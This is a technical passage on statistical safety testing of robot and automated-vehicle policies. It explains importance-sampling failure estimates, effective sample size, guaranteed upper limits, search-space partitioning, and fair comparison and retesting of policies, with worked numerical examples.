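$$\hat{P}_{\text{fail}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i)\,\mathbb{1}\{\text{run } i \text{ fails}\}, \qquad w(x) = \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

The estimate is correct on average for any $q$ that gives some probability to every scenario in which the policy can fail. If the test never includes a kind of failure, reweighting the results cannot correct for the omission.

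Suppose people step out in front of a mobile robot in 0.1% of real runs, and the robot hits them in half of those. It never fails otherwise, so its failure probability is 0.05%. The tester makes people step out in 50% of the test runs. Each of those runs has a weight of $0.001/0.5 = 0.002$. In 1,000 runs, about 500 people step out and the robot fails about 250 times, so the estimate is

$$\frac{250 \times 0.002}{1{,}000} = 0.0005$$

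The raw 25% is an attack success rate, and it mostly reflects the tester's choice to have people step out in 50% of the test runs. If they stepped out in 80%, the robot would fail in 40% of all runs. The weight would fall to 0.00125, but the estimate would still be 0.0005.

An ordinary test needs about 666,000 runs to match the precision of 1,000 weighted runs. Each weighted run contributes 0.002 with probability 0.25 and otherwise nothing, so the variance of one contribution is $0.25 \times 0.002^2 - 0.0005^2 = 7.5 \times 10^{-7}$. Each ordinary run contributes 1 with probability 0.0005 and otherwise nothing, so the variance is about $5 \times 10^{-4}$, or about 666 times larger. With these numbers of runs, the standard error in both tests is about 5% of the estimate.

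Uesato and colleagues also used their risk predictor in this way. If $f(x)$ is the predicted risk, the program accepts an ordinary posture for testing with probability $\sqrt{f(x)}$ and weights the result to correct for this selection. The square root gives the smallest variance when the predictions are exact. For the humanoid, this method needed 15,000 runs to get within a factor of three of the true failure probability with 95% confidence, while random testing needed 510,000.

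That is a 34-fold reduction, whereas finding one fall took about 3,000 times fewer runs. Estimating the failure probability requires a sample that covers all the dangerous postures, while finding a failure requires only one. If the predictor badly underestimates the risk of some postures, the program will seldom test them, and the estimate will usually be too low.

### When the base rate is wrong

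The 0.1% in the example comes from outside the test, and any error in it causes a proportional error in the result. If people really step out in 0.3% of runs, the robot's failure probability is 0.15%. The tester will still report 0.05% with a standard error of 5%, and more test runs will not reveal the mistake.

The tester might have obtained the 0.1% by counting five step-outs in 5,000 recorded sessions. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate would then be about 0.03% to 0.23%, so the failure probability could be anywhere from 0.016% to 0.12%, a much wider range than the test's standard error gives. Measuring the base rate to within 5% would take several hundred thousand sessions, but the tester can reuse those recordings for every new policy, as long as people behave the same way around it.

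Traffic researchers can sometimes check their base rates against accident records. *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* (2023) does so for a learned model of traffic at one roundabout. Its simulated drivers crashed once in about 8,000 kilometres, compared with once in 8,300 for real drivers, and the study also compared the types and severity of crashes with five years of police reports. These comparisons support the model well at that roundabout, although the overall crash rate could be correct even if some manoeuvres were too common or too rare in the simulation. Developers of assistive robots seldom have records on this scale.

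### Accelerated tests of automated vehicles

*Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (Feng, Yan and colleagues, 2021) applied importance sampling to whole traffic scenes, leaving most of the traffic natural and adding only occasional hostile manoeuvres. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) then trained a neural network to decide when to add these manoeuvres.

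A run contains many decisions, so its weight is a product over time steps:

$$W = \prod_{t} \frac{p(u_t \mid s_t)}{q(u_t \mid s_t)}$$

Here $u_t$ is what the surrounding cars do in situation $s_t$. If the probability that a car cuts in is 0.1% in natural traffic and 10% in the test, a cut-in multiplies the weight by 0.01. If the car stays in its lane, the factor is $0.999/0.9 = 1.11$. When the network does not change the traffic's behaviour, the factor is 1.

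The network is trained to make the estimate as precise as possible, rather than to cause as many crashes as possible. Its reward penalises crashes with large weights, because a few of them can make the estimate jump. The team trained it only on critical moments, when a crash could soon follow, and discarded more than 99% of the time steps. In a simpler task of just causing crashes, ordinary reinforcement learning on all the data made no progress.

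In simulated 400-metre drives on a two-lane motorway, the tested car crashed about once in 310 runs with the hostile manoeuvres and once in 6.3 million runs in natural traffic. The raw crash rate with the hostile manoeuvres was therefore about 20,000 times too high, but the weighted rate agreed with the natural one. Estimating the natural crash rate to within 30% took about 91,000 runs with the new method and 190 million with natural traffic.

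The check is less exact than it looks, because at that crash rate the team's 234 million natural runs contained only about 37 crashes, which leaves the natural rate itself uncertain by about a quarter in either direction. A version of the method that learned from its own test traffic underestimated the crash rate. An estimate that is correct on average over infinitely many tests can still be too low in the test a developer runs.

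The team also drove a real car on two test tracks while a computer added virtual traffic to what the car detected. The estimates reached the same precision after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, while natural traffic would have required more than 20 million on each. Feng and colleagues varied the movements of other vehicles and the road layout, but not conditions such as weather, so the estimates exclude crashes caused by fog, for example.

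### Uneven weights

Products of many ratios can make importance sampling almost useless. Suppose a simulated person bumps the robot with a probability of 10% at each step, and the tester raises this to 20%. That looks like a mild change. But over 100 steps, the factors of 0.5 for a bump and 1.125 for no bump multiply into weights that differ enormously, and a few runs dominate the result. A standard measure of this is the effective sample size:

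$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_i W_i\big)^2}{\sum_i W_i^2}$$

In this example, 1,000 runs have an expected effective sample size of only about 2. If the tester changes the probability at just five critical steps, the expected effective sample size is about 740, which is why sparse changes help. *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (2024) warns that the variance can make importance sampling severely inefficient in complex traffic scenes.

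*Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) applied the technique to a real arm that puts a banana on a plate. The team used a learned risk score to choose difficult starting positions for 50 trials, which had an effective sample size of 12.4 after weighting. The estimated failure rate was 11.2% for the original policy (95% interval 6.2% to 16.7%) and 3.7% for the improved system (95% interval 1.3% to 6.6%). The team calls these estimates imprecise, and the intervals leave out any uncertainty in the risk score.

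The effective sample size indicates how uneven the weights are but does not directly measure the estimate's precision. In the step-out example it is only about 500, because half the runs have almost no weight, yet the estimate is as precise as one from 666,000 ordinary runs.

### A guaranteed upper limit

In the step-out example, the tester could make people step out in every run. That would cut the variance to a third, but the test would miss every other cause of failure. Suppose the robot also fails in one ordinary run in 10,000 because of glare on its camera, which raises its true failure probability to 0.06%. In the mixed test, there is a 95% chance that none of the 500 ordinary runs will include a glare failure, so the estimate will stay near 0.05%. In most of the remaining cases, the failure occurs once, with a weight of almost 2, and the estimate jumps to about 0.25%.

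Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, derive an upper limit that allows for such surprises. Their test draws a share $\alpha$ of its runs from the region where failures seem likely and the rest from the ordinary distribution. No weight can then exceed $W_{\max} = 1/(1-\alpha)$. If $\bar{Z}$ is the weighted estimate and $\hat{V}$ the sample variance of the weighted results, then with confidence $1-\beta$

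$$P_{\text{fail}} \le \bar{Z} + \sqrt{\frac{2\hat{V}\ln(2/\beta)}{N}} + \frac{7\,W_{\max}\ln(2/\beta)}{3(N-1)}$$

For the original step-out test, with $\alpha = 0.5$, 1,000 runs and 95% confidence, the three terms are about 0.05%, 0.007% and 1.7%. The guaranteed limit is therefore nearly 1.8%, about 35 times the estimate. The last term is large because the formula includes no assumptions about the ordinary runs, and 500 of them without a failure are too few to rule out a failure rate of 0.6%. The 5% standard error accurately describes the test's precision only if all failures are caused by people stepping out.

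The last term shrinks as $1/N$, while the uncertainty of an ordinary test shrinks as $1/\sqrt{N}$. The weighted test therefore eventually gives the tighter limit, but in this example only after roughly 200,000 runs. Dietrich and colleagues found the same faster convergence in a simulated braking task. For a robot arm limited to a few hundred real trials, a weighted test is useful for estimating the risk of known hazards but cannot certify that there are no others.

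### Dividing the search space

Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues (2021), in *Part-X*, ask what a tester can conclude when the testing budget runs out without a failure. Their method divides the space of scenarios into boxes and assesses each one separately. It needs a graded measure that is positive when the system passes and negative when it fails. For an assistive arm, this could be the gripper's smallest distance from the face minus the required five centimetres.

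The program runs a few scenarios in each box and fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the measure at untested points and gives a standard error for each prediction. If the lowest predicted margin in a box is 8 centimetres with a standard error of 2, the lower 95% limit is $8 - 1.96 \times 2 = 4.1$ centimetres, so the program classifies the box as safe. If the lowest prediction is 3 centimetres with the same standard error, the limit is −0.9 centimetres, so the program divides the box into smaller ones and runs more scenarios there. It classifies a box as failing when even the highest plausible margin is negative.

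The program stops when it has classified every box, the remaining boxes are too small to cut, or the runs are used up. Classified boxes still receive some runs, and the program reopens a box if new results cast doubt on its label. The tester ends up with a map of safe, failing and undecided regions, an estimate of the probability that failures exist, and the share of the space that fails. The program can also build such a map from the runs of another search. Boxes where that search made few runs stay undecided, so the tester can distinguish a region that seems safe from one that was hardly tested.

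The share of the space where the robot fails can differ from its failure probability, because some scenarios occur more often than others. If the robot fails whenever the person extends an arm beyond 90% of its range, the failing boxes fill 10% of the space. But if people extend an arm that far in only one session out of 500, the failure probability is 0.2%. To calculate the failure probability, the tester has to weight each box by how often its scenarios occur, which again requires good base rates.

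The probability statements also depend on the Gaussian process. If failures occupy a narrow strip between the tested points, the model may predict a comfortable margin there and label the box safe. The method assumes that the same scenario always gives the same result, which is untrue of policies that choose actions partly at random. It also works best with few parameters, because the number of boxes, like the number of cells in a quality diversity archive, can grow exponentially with the number of parameters.

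### Comparing two policies

To search equally hard against two policies, a tester needs the same limits on realism, the same number of simulator runs and several random seeds for each. The count should include the runs that trained the adversary or the risk predictor, which are easy to leave out. For example, in one simulated task, He, Tian and colleagues gave the compared policies the same number of demonstrations, but their own method, as they state, also used 40,000 scenes to train the risk predictor. It is also better to report results at several search budgets, because a policy that resists 1,000 attempts may still fail within 10,000.

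Rare failures make it difficult even to rank policies. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid policy from different stages of training. By the end of random testing, 36 had not fallen once, so the tester could only guess which of these was best. The policy chosen using the risk-guided estimates fell less than a third as often as the policy chosen by random testing would on average.

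The tester should rerun failures with fresh random seeds before comparing them, because picking the worst of many noisy results exaggerates how bad they are, as happened with Goel and colleagues' altered objects. Rerunning a scene with its original seed helps show what went wrong, but it repeats the same random draws and so doesn't correct the exaggeration.

The same effect makes a policy look better than it is when a developer picks the best of many training rounds by test score. He, Tian and colleagues warn that some of their lowest failure rates may be too low for this reason. Computing the final score on a separate set of runs avoids the problem.

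The tester can then run each policy on the failing scenes found for the other. Suppose equal searches find 40 failing scenes for policy A and 40 for policy B, which makes the two look equally robust. With fresh seeds, A fails in 30 of the scenes found for B, while B fails in only 8 of those found for A. B is probably more robust, since A shares most of B's weaknesses and has many of its own. This test is fairer than comparing how each policy does on its own failures, because neither policy is tested on scenes chosen to make it fail.

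Different teams can also compare policies on a shared set of scenes, as in HRIBench. In *Test case sampling optimization for safety validation of automated driving systems*, Qian, Xu and colleagues (2026) select such a set from a large collection of recorded driving, aiming for one that represents ordinary traffic and also covers the rare high-risk cases. But a fixed set becomes less informative once developers train on it.

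On real robots, small differences in the setup can affect success more than the choice of policy. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) ran each of two shirt-folding policies five times from each of five starting arrangements. The policies succeeded in 72% and 80% of runs. Both always succeeded from three arrangements and mostly failed from another. If one policy had faced mainly the easy arrangements and the other the hard ones, the comparison would have been meaningless.

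After someone reorganised the laboratory, the team retested one of the policies from four of the same arrangements. It succeeded in none of eight runs, compared with 13 of 20 before. A drop that large would occur by chance only about once in 500 times, so something that mattered to the policy had probably changed in the room. Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend matching the starting positions with image overlays and alternating the policies within one session. They also advise that the person judging the runs should not know which policy is running.

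### Testing again after retraining

Rerunning old failures shows only whether a repair worked, so Dawson and colleagues searched again after each repair. In the study by Uesato and colleagues, one search method reran every starting posture from which the humanoid had fallen during training. One of the five final policies no longer fell from any of these postures but still fell from others, so this method found none of its remaining failures.

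Retraining can also create new failures. He, Tian and colleagues retrained a simulated four-legged robot on terrain that a risk model rated as dangerous, and compared it with the original in 119,920 matched runs. The retrained robot succeeded in 681 runs that the original had failed, but failed in 335 where the original had succeeded. Overall it was clearly better, with an estimated failure rate of 1.5 per 10,000 runs instead of 3.6. However, a developer who retested only the original's failures would have missed the 335 new ones.

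Training on difficult scenes can make a policy worse in ordinary ones. In two of the team's simulated manipulation benchmarks, the retrained policy on its own failed more often than the original (2.1% vs. 1.9% in the first, 16.3% vs. 14.4% in the second). The team therefore kept both policies and used the risk score to choose between them, which reduced the failure rates to 1.4% and 13.3%. In the second benchmark, the combination fixed 19 failures and introduced 8. Two equally good systems would differ by at least that much about 5% of the time.

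The same risk model selected the training scenes, switched between the policies and, for the walking robot and the banana task, guided the final test. This saves work, but a kind of failure the model cannot detect is likely to be missed at all three stages. Every candidate scenario has some chance of being run in the test, so the estimate remains correct on average, but the few runs that reveal such a failure may carry very large weights.

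A retrained policy therefore needs a sample of ordinary runs and a new search with the same budget as the first, preferably with an adversary trained from scratch. If the developer reruns the old failures, they should also rerun the original policy on them, with fresh seeds. Without that comparison, the developer could credit retraining with cutting failures in those scenes from 100% to 60%, even if the original policy would also fail in only 60% of them when rerun.
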